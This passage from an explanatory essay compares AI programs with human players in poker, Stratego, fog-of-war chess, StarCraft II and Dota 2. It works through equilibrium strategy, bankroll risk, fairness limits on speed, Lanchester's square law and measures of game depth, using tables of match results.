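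Provost and colleagues had newer models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 mbb per hand after the luck adjustment. GPT-4 lost 1,362. Grok 4 lost about 600, little better than the 646 lost by a program that always folded. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had won 291 and 209 mbb per hand, but after it, they had estimated losses of 178 and 204. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard stated on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no major language model had won.

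GPT-5.3's loss is close to what the four specialists lost to Libratus, but that doesn't make it their equal. The opponents differed, and GTO Wizard AI doesn't try to exploit a player's habits, while GPT-5.3 has obvious ones. When its opponent opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its very best hands, so a careful opponent would know when to fold. It also misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands.

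Tournaments between language models mostly don't show which model is best. In one on PokerBattle.ai, nine models played with a big blind of $20, and OpenAI's o3 came first (tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*). SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives o3's profit as $36,691 over 3,799 hands, which is $3,050, or about 150 big blinds, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Even if the standard deviation was only ten big blinds per hand, luck would typically move each model's total by about 600 big blinds.

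Lin et al. (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, found that training alone did not make language models play accurately, but that a model that could consult a poker-solving program played much better. Most of that model's skill presumably comes from the solver.

### Equilibrium play against weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in two-player poker if the players alternate positions. It wins on average against opponents who make certain mistakes, such as calling with a hand they should always fold, but a different strategy could win more from them.

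In the small bluffing game, the equilibrium bettor averages 0.75 chips per hand even against an opponent who always folds. Against that opponent, bluffing with every bad hand would win a full chip each time. Never bluffing would average one chip against an opponent who always calls. Either strategy drops to 0.5 if the opponent notices and changes, so the bettor has to risk 0.25 to gain 0.25.

In the test by Provost and colleagues, GTO Wizard AI won 646 mbb per hand against a program that always folded, while raising every time would have won 750. GTO Wizard AI probably won less because it folded some of its own worst hands first, as equilibrium play requires.

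Libratus did almost nothing to exploit its opponents, because doing so would have opened it to exploitation. Learning a person's habits also takes many hands, because the luck that obscures which player is better also obscures the mistakes each one makes. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that existing methods for exploiting opponents need too much data to compete with humans except in small games.

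### Games with more than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players simultaneously choose places on a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. Any arrangement with equal spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a place from a different equilibrium, two may end up side by side, and the resulting arrangement is not an equilibrium.

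In games with more than two players, the other players can also affect who wins. Players can collude, and in poker one player's blunders can enrich a mediocre player at the same table. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in these games.

Pluribus used it anyway. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus also won when two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. So it played well without the guarantee, but the evidence for its strength is noisy match results rather than a proof.

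### The stake as a resource

A poker player who runs out of money can't wait for skill to show. Suppose a player has a bankroll of B big blinds and never changes stakes. To lose twice that amount, the player would first have to lose B and then lose B again, so doubling the bankroll squares the risk of ruin. The risk therefore falls exponentially with the bankroll. The standard formula, which treats the results as a normally distributed random walk, is

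risk of ruin = e^(−2wB / s²)

It assumes that the player goes on indefinitely against opponents who never run out of money. With s = 24 big blinds, as in the DeepStack match, it gives these risks:

| Bankroll (big blinds) | Win rate of 50 mbb | Win rate of 147 mbb | Win rate of 492 mbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97% | 90% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 36% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 20,000 | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

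The top row is only approximate, because a player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand.

A good professional with 2,000 big blinds will therefore probably go broke, despite being better than the opponents. After 40,000 hands, the player's average profit would be 2,000 big blinds, but the standard deviation is 4,800. Ruin usually comes long before the 885,000 hands needed to show the player's skill.

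A weaker opponent can therefore use a larger bankroll much as a chess player uses an extra rook. If both sides can go broke and the weaker has A big blinds, the better player's chance of going broke first is

(1 − e^(−kA)) / (e^(kB) − e^(−kA)), where k = 2w / s²

If both players start with 2,000 big blinds, a player with an edge of 50 mbb goes broke first 41% of the time. If the opponent starts with 20,000 instead, this rises to 70%. Against that opponent, the better player would need an edge of about 100 mbb to have an even chance of winning, and with DeepStack's edge would go broke only 3% of the time.

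The better player can also reduce the risk of going broke by lowering the stakes. At a tenth of the stakes, the same money is worth 20,000 big blinds, and the risk for the player with a 50 mbb edge falls from 71% to 3%, even against an opponent with unlimited money. The profit per hand also falls to a tenth. The weaker side should want higher stakes, so it matters a great deal who sets them.

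## Stratego and chess with hidden pieces

Stratego and fog-of-war chess hide information, as poker does, but neither uses cards or dice, so any luck comes from the players' choices and their guesses about what they can't see.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10 × 10 board. The opponent can see where each piece is, but not its type until it fights. The players take turns moving one piece, and moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle. The battle reveals both pieces, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

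Fog-of-war chess, also called dark chess, starts from the normal chess position, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the king, sometimes with a piece the opponent could not see.

### Why the poker methods fail

The strongest poker programs track every hand each player could hold. In Texas hold'em, a player can have 1,326 hands, and two players' hands can combine in about 1.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to store easily. The pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, which is too many to track individually.

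In fog-of-war chess, a player typically has to consider about 17,000 possible positions, which is a more manageable number, but the poker methods also need every position that the opponent might consider possible, every position that the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) shows two completely different positions, each reached after two moves by each side, that are linked by nine steps of "I think that you think", so a poker method would have to include both. In an extreme case, where the pawns are locked and both sides shuffle their pieces behind them, at least 4 × 10^18 positions are linked in this way.

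### DeepNash

Google DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play and did not search ahead during games. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online games site. It won 42 of the 50 games counted.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result was less impressive than it looked. Most players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Sokota's team built a rival program and so may be biased, but the 2023 result supports their criticism.

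### Ataraxos

Their program, Ataraxos, also learned through self-play. In games with hidden information, this training can cycle through the same strategies, as it can with bluffing and calling in the small poker game described earlier. The researchers reduced this cycling with a penalty that keeps the program's choices fairly random. Both the penalty and the program's changes start large and shrink during training. When the penalty fell too fast, the program often became easy to exploit.

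Ataraxos uses one neural network to arrange its pieces, another to move them, and a third to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those hidden pieces from the third network. It tries candidate moves against these arrangements, plays each line out for up to 40 moves between the two players, and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probabilities of the more successful moves and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

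The adjustment has to stay small because the search simulates the opponent with Ataraxos's own network, and other players play differently. When the researchers removed the rule that kept the search close to the network's original choices, the program was about 360 Elo points weaker than it was with no search.

Training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

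In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. They played over three weeks so that Niemeijer could study the program, which he knew would not adapt to him. He earned extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos then played 40 games against people attending the world championship and won 38.

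### How Obscuro searches

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for fog-of-war chess, played its matches against humans on an ordinary desktop computer. Each turn, it lists every position consistent with its observations and samples up to a few hundred of them.

It also keeps some positions that it has ruled out, because the opponent may still think they are possible. Without them it could not bluff. In one of its games against itself, White captured with a bishop on d6, a square White knew Black was defending. The white queen wasn't protecting the bishop, but Black couldn't see that, so taking the bishop risked losing Black's own queen. A program that considered only the true position would expect Black to take the bishop and reject the move.

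Obscuro stops considering a position once it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This cuts off long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks, on the assumption that they rarely affect the best move. That assumption can be wrong, and nothing guarantees that the method won't make the program play worse.

Obscuro builds a tree of possible continuations from the remaining positions. It uses a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the method from poker, to improve both sides' strategies, while adding new positions to the tree where those strategies lead. Stockfish 14 evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board. When time runs out, Obscuro either plays the move with the highest probability or chooses at random among at most three moves. Limiting the randomness helped because the calculated probabilities fluctuate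 during the search, and Obscuro scored 70% against a version without the limit.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm had presented in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021). It then played people with fog-of-war ratings from 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com, winning 97 games and losing three. The researchers excluded another 17 games, for reasons such as disconnections and opponents clearly losing on purpose. Finally, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human, rated 2318, by 16 games to four, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move.

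### What Obscuro's losses show

A chess player who loses from a drawn position must have made a mistake, but a player can lose at fog-of-war chess just because a good gamble failed.

Suppose White opens by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares, and Black replies by moving the queen's pawn two squares. White threatens to take that pawn, and can also move the queen to a4, where it attacks the black king along a diagonal that Black can't fully see. No reply deals with both threats. White's best strategy is to bring the queen out occasionally and usually develop a knight instead, so a Black player who saves the pawn will sometimes lose the king on the next move.

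Obscuro can lose this way too, so even the weakest player has some chance of beating it. In 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because of an unseen queen attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games may be consistent with perfect play. A player who doesn't know what to aim for has only a tiny chance, though, and Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against an opponent that moved at random.

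Most of the 20 games against the top human were decided when one side lost material to something it couldn't see, so we can't infer from Obscuro's four losses how far it is from perfect play. The size of its lead over the human is also uncertain, since 16 wins in 20 games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Obscuro also takes unnecessary risks against weaker players, because it doesn't try to judge how good its opponent is. In one endgame where it was slightly behind, it could sacrifice a rook to draw the enemy king forward and then attack the king with a bishop from one of two directions, chosen at random. This wins at least half the time against anyone. Against a weak opponent, it would probably do better to play on normally and wait for a mistake.

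### Does hidden information help the weaker player?

Hiding the pieces may reduce a stronger player's advantage less than people often assume, even though it conceals threats and lets a lucky guess decide a game. The best way to test this is to compare games with and without hidden pieces between players with a similar gap in strength. In chess with hidden pieces, Obscuro with half a second per move led a copy with a quarter of a second by 47 Elo points. In the last of Strangmüller's tests of ordinary chess, described earlier, the Komodo with more time led its copy by 51 points.

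| Game | Stronger copy won | Draws | Weaker copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog-of-war chess (Obscuro) | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Ordinary chess (Komodo) | 19% | 77% | 4% |

The weaker copy won about eight times as often in fog-of-war chess as in ordinary chess, but it avoided defeat in only 51% of games, down from 81%. So a slightly weaker player is better off with the fog only if they need a win. Some of the difference comes from other rules, since fog-of-war chess counts stalemate as a win and lets a player with almost no pieces left play on.

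When the skill gap is large, the stronger player still wins nearly every game. The table shows the main results, with each lead calculated from the Elo formula.

| Program and game | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash, Stratego | 2023 championship players | 19–0–9 | 68% | 130 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 15–4–1 | 85% | 301 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 2025 championship attendees | 38–0–2 | 95% | 512 |
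| Ataraxos, Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31–5–14 | 67% | 123 |
| Obscuro, fog-of-war chess | Previous best program | 834–33–133 | 85% | 302 |
| Obscuro, fog-of-war chess | Players rated 1450–2006 | 97–0–3 | 97% | 604 |
| Obscuro, fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked human | 16–0–4 | 80% | 241 |

These margins over the best humans are much smaller than those in ordinary chess. Leela started every game without a knight and still beat Caruana and Nakamura by a combined 22.5–2.5, at the same time control Obscuro used. Obscuro scored 80% with all its pieces.

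Hidden information probably explains part of this difference, but we can't say how much. Developers have spent decades improving chess engines, while Obscuro is one research team's second attempt at fog-of-war chess. But fog-of-war chess had only about 19,000 active players on Chess.com in 2025, so its best human player has probably faced less competition than a top grandmaster. That should have made Obscuro's margin larger.

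How well the better player does depends on more than the amount of hidden information. Barrage Stratego hides far less than the full game because each side has only eight pieces, yet Ataraxos had a much smaller lead over Niemeijer in Barrage. Barrage games are shorter and involve more risk and bluffing, so a single wrong guess matters more. In the full game, good and bad guesses have more time to cancel out, as lucky and unlucky rolls do in a long backgammon match. The comparison between the two Stratego games isn't exact, because Niemeijer had already played 50 Barrage games against a version of the program without search.

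Hidden information also gives the stronger player more ways to use its skill. Ataraxos's third network infers the opponent's pieces from how they have moved. Using it added about 70 Elo points compared with assuming that the opponent moves at random, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Players also found Ataraxos's own pieces unusually hard to identify. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that people may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos doesn't overreact and reveal its secrets.

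### Missing pieces in the fog

None of these matches started with a material handicap, so they don't show what a missing knight or rook would be worth when pieces are hidden. There are reasons to expect it would be worth less than in ordinary chess.

With perfect play, every position in ordinary chess is a win, a draw or a loss. Hidden information allows values in between. Suppose each side has only a king, which is always a draw in ordinary chess. Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's is on c6, both players know this, and it is White's turn. White moves to b6 or c7 at random. Black can't see which, and has to move. Black's only safe square is b8 if White went to b6, and a7 if White went to c7. Black guesses wrong, and loses, half the time.

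A player with less material can also force guesses like this. In one game against the top human, Obscuro was losing, down a knight or bishop. It sent its queen around the edge of the board to hunt the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. The human could easily have stopped the attack or launched one of their own, but didn't see the queen coming and lost the king. This would not work in ordinary chess, where players can see the whole board.

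But hiding the pieces makes moving second slightly more of a disadvantage. When Obscuro played itself, White scored 57.5%, compared with about 55% in ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm attribute White's larger advantage to the diagonal on which the queen can attack Black's king early in the game.

All these games also hide information from both players equally. If only one player were in the fog, the other would have a huge advantage. Zhang and Sandholm point out that a fog-of-war player whose moves could be predicted exactly would quickly lose to any competent opponent, who would in effect be playing ordinary chess. A weaker player would therefore gain much more from learning the stronger player's secrets than from both sides having secrets.

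## Real-time strategy games with limits on the AI

Real-time strategy games hide information, as Stratego does, but the players don't take turns, and they build their armies during the game. In StarCraft II, the one researchers have used most, each player starts with a small base and a few workers who gather resources. The player can spend these on soldiers, on buildings and technology that allow better soldiers, or on more workers to gather resources faster. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout. A player who loses every building loses the game.

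Both sides act continuously, so speed matters. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute, and simple programs can give tens of thousands. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the most successful programs before 2019 acted at that rate or saw the whole map at once, yet none had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player.

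### How AlphaStar learned

Vinyals's team at DeepMind built AlphaStar, a neural network that plays StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players.

AlphaStar then improved by playing against other versions of itself. The researchers penalised it for playing too differently from humans, because a program trying things at random would almost never discover long sequences such as the thousands of steps it takes to build aircraft and use them well.

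Ordinary self-play can also keep cycling through the same strategies, because StarCraft strategies beat each other somewhat as rock, paper and scissors do. The researchers therefore trained a league of three kinds of player. The main agents practised most against the opponents they struggled to beat. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, much as the adversaries described earlier trained to beat KataGo. "League exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. Frozen copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them.

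The final league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The researchers counted circles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About three million circles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which suggests that the main agents had become good all-round players.

### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported the program's first matches against professionals, played in December 2018. An early version beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, though he was playing Protoss, one of the game's three races, instead of the one he specialised in. After another week of training, AlphaStar also beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, 5–0.

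In those matches AlphaStar could see everything in view of its units anywhere on the map, whereas a human sees one screen at a time and has to move the camera. For a live game in January 2019, DeepMind used a new version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it.

According to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), MaNa won by exploiting AlphaStar's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa suspects that the short training and the camera were the main causes. But the earlier agents may have had similar flaws that MaNa needed a few games to find.

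### The dispute over speed

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, since it averaged about 280 actions per minute in the ten games and MaNa averaged 390. It also took about 350 milliseconds to react.

Many players objected that the averages were misleading. Korzekwa compared recordings of AlphaStar's games with 15 games between professionals.

| Actions per minute | Human professionals | AlphaStar |
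|---|---|---|
| Average in the second game against MaNa | 270 | 180 |
| Highest five-second rate in that game | 615 | 495 |
| Typical peak during combat | 200–350 | about 500 or more |

MaNa acted fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, when each action moved a unit out of danger, picked a target or used a special ability. AlphaStar also never misclicked. Its lowest peak speed in a win over MaNa was just under 500 actions per minute, whereas one professional in Korzekwa's sample won a game without exceeding 215 in combat.

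Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won the matches through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than critics assumed. Human players mix combat orders with routine ones, such as holding down a key to train many soldiers, so the limit of human speed is hard to determine. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

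The earlier programs were even faster than AlphaStar and still lost, so AlphaStar must also have made better decisions than they did. Its wins over MaNa came from both its speed and its decisions, so they don't show that its decisions were better than his.

### AlphaStar under stricter limits

For its next test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, not counting repeats. AlphaStar had to use the in-game camera, took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw, and waited an average of 370 milliseconds between looks at the game.

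In the researchers' smaller experiments, limiting AlphaStar to a camera view made it weaker, as did lowering its action limit. Surprisingly, raising the action limit also made it weaker. The researchers suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies.

The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's European server in 2019, completing 30 games as each race. It was rated 6275 as Protoss, 6048 as Terran and 5835 as Zerg. These ratings put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players and in the Grandmaster league, which Korzekwa says is reserved for the top 200 in each region.

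The researchers also calculated a rating of 6334 for TLO from his 200 latest games. By the server's formula, that gives him an expected win rate of about 54% against the Protoss version and 81% against the Zerg version. AlphaStar had earlier beaten him 5–0, but with looser limits and when he wasn't playing his best race. So, with roughly human speed and vision, AlphaStar was better than nearly everyone but not clearly better than a good professional.

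TLO, a co-author of the paper who helped set the limits, called them "very fair" and said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games have no generally accepted standard of fairness. A computer can still carry out a different, precise action at every step, so it may achieve more than a person with the same number of actions.

Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against this version. The program's action rate peaked at around 380 a minute, outside combat. It also made mistakes that skilled people almost never make, such as trapping itself in its base with its own buildings. Most opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so the ratings don't show how well it would have done against people who had studied it.

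### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's main building. Their characters, called heroes, grow stronger by earning gold and buying equipment. Each player controls only one hero, so giving many orders quickly matters less than in StarCraft, and speed is usually measured by reaction time.

OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes with copies of one neural network, which learned through ten months of self-play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. It also received at once all the information available to its team, while a person has to click around the map to find it.

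| Date | Opponent | Conditions | OpenAI Five's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Former professionals | OpenAI Five chose its own heroes | 2–0 |
| August 2018 | Former professionals | The audience chose its heroes | 0–1 |
| August 2018 | Top players at The International | Someone else chose both teams | 0–2 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 17 heroes available | 2–0 |
| April 2019 | 3,193 public teams | 17 heroes available | 7,215–42 |

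The game in which the audience picked the program's heroes is the closest thing here to a handicap match. OpenAI reported that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost. For the first game, when it had picked its own heroes, its estimate was 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. By the Elo formula, the difference between the two estimates is equivalent to a rating gap of about 1,120 points. These are the program's own estimates, and one loss can't confirm them, but they show that a choice made before the game can matter as much as a large difference in skill.

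The rules also affected which skills were useful. In the first three games, each hero had an indestructible courier to deliver equipment. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so OpenAI Five could attack almost constantly. These couriers were removed before The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program still had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game there, but lost both.

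Eight months later, OpenAI Five beat OG in two games that were still restricted. Players could choose from only 17 of 117 heroes, and the developers had removed items that let a player control several units at once. Fixed scripts handled some of OpenAI Five's decisions, such as the order in which it bought equipment. The Register (2019) objected that this was a simpler game than the one professionals play. The result shows that OpenAI Five could beat the best team at the restricted game, but two games are too few to show how much better it was.

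The public games are more numerous but less demanding. People abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, often as soon as they fell behind. Excluding these games lowers its win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, and GamesBeat reported that one team won ten games, which suggests that it had a weakness people could find and exploit repeatedly.

OpenAI Five was also far from perfect. The developers trained a new network from scratch with about a fifth of the original's computing power, and it won over 98% of games against the version that had beaten OG.

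AlphaStar and OpenAI Five remain the landmark results in StarCraft II and Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II. Newer research often has language models choose a strategy while other software handles the individual units, which removes most of the speed problem. The results are modest so far, as the title of *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) indicates.

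### Opponents with extra resources

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played people on equal terms, apart from the choice of heroes, so their matches don't show how large a resource handicap they could overcome. The direct evidence comes from weaker programs. StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent has ten levels, and the top three cheat by seeing the whole map. The highest of these also gather resources faster.

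*TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested two programs against these opponents. TStarBot1 learned by trial and error to choose among prepared actions, such as constructing a certain building. TStarBot2 followed rules its developers had written. Neither received extra resources or a full view of the map.

| Built-in opponent | Its main unfair advantage | TStarBot1's score | TStarBot2's score |
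|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 | none | 90% | 99% |
| Level 8 | sees the whole map | 99% | 100% |
| Level 9 | extra resources | 97% | 98% |
| Level 10 ("Insane") | extra resources | 81% | 90% |

Seeing the whole map didn't help the built-in opponent, presumably because it made little use of the information. Extra resources did help it, and the two programs' performance against it fell by about 300 to 350 Elo points between levels 9 and 10. This estimate is rough because scores near 100% depend on a few games.

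These opponents were weak, even with the extra resources. Sun and colleagues cite players' informal guesses that level 10 ranks somewhere between the top 50% and the top 30% of players. DeepMind put level 7 at around gold, which is one or two leagues lower. If both guesses are right and the levels play alike apart from the cheating, the cheating raises the AI by only a league or two.

The TStarBots weren't strong either. In even games against people about as strong as the level 10 opponent, they won 4 and lost 16. TStarBot1 relied on attacking very early with cheap units, and people beat it consistently once they noticed the pattern. So a mediocre program can beat a richer opponent that spends its money badly. Such a win is weak evidence about what a superhuman program could do against a professional with the same extra income.

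### Lanchester's square law

A simple model of battle shows why numbers are hard to overcome. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it during the First World War. Suppose armies of A and B soldiers shoot at each other, and everyone can reach a target. Each soldier in the first army removes enemies at a rate a, and each soldier in the second at a rate b. Then

rate of change of A = −bB

rate of change of B = −aA

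As the battle goes on, aA² and bB² both fall at the same rate, 2abAB, so the difference between them never changes and the army with the larger value wins. An army's fighting strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number.

If the second army is twice as large, then B = 2A, and the first army wins only if

aA² > b(2A)², or a > 4b

To win, an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers who are each more than four times as effective as the enemy's. Being harder to kill counts as well as doing more damage, so soldiers who do twice the damage and can survive twice as much would just match the larger army. An army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers more than nine times as effective.

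The square appears because a larger army both deals more damage and spreads the enemy's damage over more soldiers. If 100 soldiers fight 80 equally good ones, the larger army wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 left.

The same formula shows how a better commander can win with fewer soldiers. An army of 100 would lose to 140 equally good soldiers, who would have about 98 left. But if the 140 arrive in two groups of 70, the army of 100 beats the first group with about 71 left and then narrowly beats the second. AlphaStar's fast, precise control in battle also made each unit more effective.

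In a narrow passage, only the soldiers at the front can fight. Extra soldiers replace losses but don't add damage, so an army's strength grows with the number of soldiers instead of the square of that number. This gives an outnumbered player a good reason to fight there, because matching an army twice as large requires soldiers who are only twice as effective, instead of four times.

In 2015 Marius Stanescu, Nicolas Barriga and Michael Buro fitted a version of Lanchester's model to simulated StarCraft battles, estimating each unit type's strength from past results. The model predicted the outcomes accurately. Their program also won more games when it used the model to decide whether to attack or retreat than when it simulated each battle. But a formula with one fixed strength per unit can't work for every battle, because ground soldiers who can't shoot at aircraft have no strength against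 them, however many soldiers there are.

### Why early advantages grow

In a game with an economy, a small shortage at the start can grow into a large one, because workers gather the resources needed to make more workers. A missing knight in chess doesn't compound in this way, although trades make it matter more.

Suppose each player starts with ten workers, doubles that number every three minutes, and can have at most 80. The table compares a player who loses five workers at the start with one who loses five after six minutes.

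| Minute | Workers with no losses | Workers after losing five at the start | Workers after losing five at minute 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If each army is proportional to the number of workers, a player who lost five workers at the start faces twice as many soldiers at minute 9. By Lanchester's square law, that player's soldiers need to be four times as effective to fight evenly. A player who suffered the later loss instead needs soldiers only about 31% more effective, since (80/70)² is 1.31. By minute 12 all the players have the same number of workers, though the one who lost none has had more to spend until then. The opponent should therefore attack before the handicapped player catches up.

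Early versions of OpenAI Five looked for big fights instead of gathering resources. If they gained an early lead, they won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided the fights, the early versions fell behind with no way to recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. The later version avoided fights when it was behind and gathered resources instead.

Skill compounds too, because a better player can make an economy grow faster. Suppose the stronger player starts with half as many workers but doubles them every two and a half minutes, while the opponent takes three minutes. Without a limit on workers, the stronger player would catch up after 15 minutes. AlphaStar's games lasted about ten minutes, so against an opponent who attacks in time, this faster growth would close the gap too late.

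## Which games let skill overcome a large handicap

Games differ in how well a better player can recover from a bad start. A StarCraft player who loses workers can train new ones, but a chess player who starts without a knight never gets it back. Skill might overcome larger handicaps in deeper games, where there is more to learn. Testing this requires a measure of depth that works for any game.

### Skill chains

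One such measure is the length of a skill chain, a sequence of players in which each beats the next with a fixed probability. If that probability is 75% and there are no draws, the Elo formula gives the size of each step:

400 × log10(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 Elo

A game whose players' ratings span 2,000 Elo therefore has about ten levels of skill. If a player only has to win 60% of the time against someone one level down, each level is 70 Elo wide and the same game has 28 levels.

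Bill Robertie, the backgammon champion who played TD-Gammon, used chains of this kind to compare games. In *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (The Gammon Press, 2014), he starts with the best player in the world, finds someone that player beats 75% of the time, and repeats this step down to a complete beginner. He calls the number of steps the game's complexity number. Chess ratings run from about 2800 down to a theoretical low of zero, and Robertie counts 200 points as a step, so chess gets 14.

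To make the comparison fair, he chose contests that last about as long as a tournament chess game, four to five hours. In backgammon, that is a 25-point match. He put Go at 40, Scrabble at 10, and backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em at 8.

Most of these numbers are guesses. Robertie says he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and hold'em. Another version of his list, in The Independent's *Backgammon*, gives poker a 10.

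The 40 for Go is probably far too high. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) quotes a count by S. Ravera based on European Go ratings. Ravera found only 13 classes of player from near-beginners to the strongest professionals, with each class beating the one below it 75% of the time. Chess has about the same number.

Cauwet and colleagues still accept 40 levels as reasonable for Go, because they define a step between levels as a 60% chance of winning, which turns Ravera's 13 classes into about 35. But they list only 16 levels for chess. With 60% steps, the 2,800 points in Robertie's chess scale would make about 40 levels, so much of the apparent gap between chess and Go comes from using different steps for the two games.

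A chain's length also depends on who is allowed to play. Cauwet and colleagues describe Go players who use their first few stones to encode a number, then resign if their opponent's number is lower. With enough numbers, the chain can be astronomically long, although none of these players knows anything about Go. A contest over who was born first also has a very long chain.

### Simple games and chaotic games

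In *Depth in Strategic Games* (2017), Frank Lantz and colleagues looked at what players can learn. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2021) explains their idea of a "strategy ladder". A beginner at a deep game can see a few simple strategies and, with practice, keeps finding better, more complicated ones.

A game with one easy winning strategy is shallow, because once players learn it they have nothing more to learn. Tic-tac-toe is also shallow, since most people soon learn to draw every game.

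A game can also be shallow because its strategies are too hard. If the result depends so chaotically on each move that analysing half the possibilities is no better than guessing, someone who studies for a year will still play like a beginner. Blass's artificial game, in which the winner depends on whether a huge number is odd or even, is like this. In a passage quoted by Game Developer, Lantz and colleagues compare such problems to searching for a needle in a haystack, which takes a lot of work but doesn't reward cleverness.

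So a game's size is a poor guide to its depth. According to the same article, checkers on a 100 × 100 board would be very complex to compute but no more interesting to play.

Depth may also depend on the player. In *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2019) argue that one person may do well at long-term planning and another at bluffing, and that programs differ in similar ways. A game can therefore have many levels of skill for one kind of player and very few for another.

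### Rating chess, Go, backgammon and poker in the same way

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, used records of real games instead of guesses like Robertie's. They wanted to help courts decide whether games such as poker depend mainly on chance.

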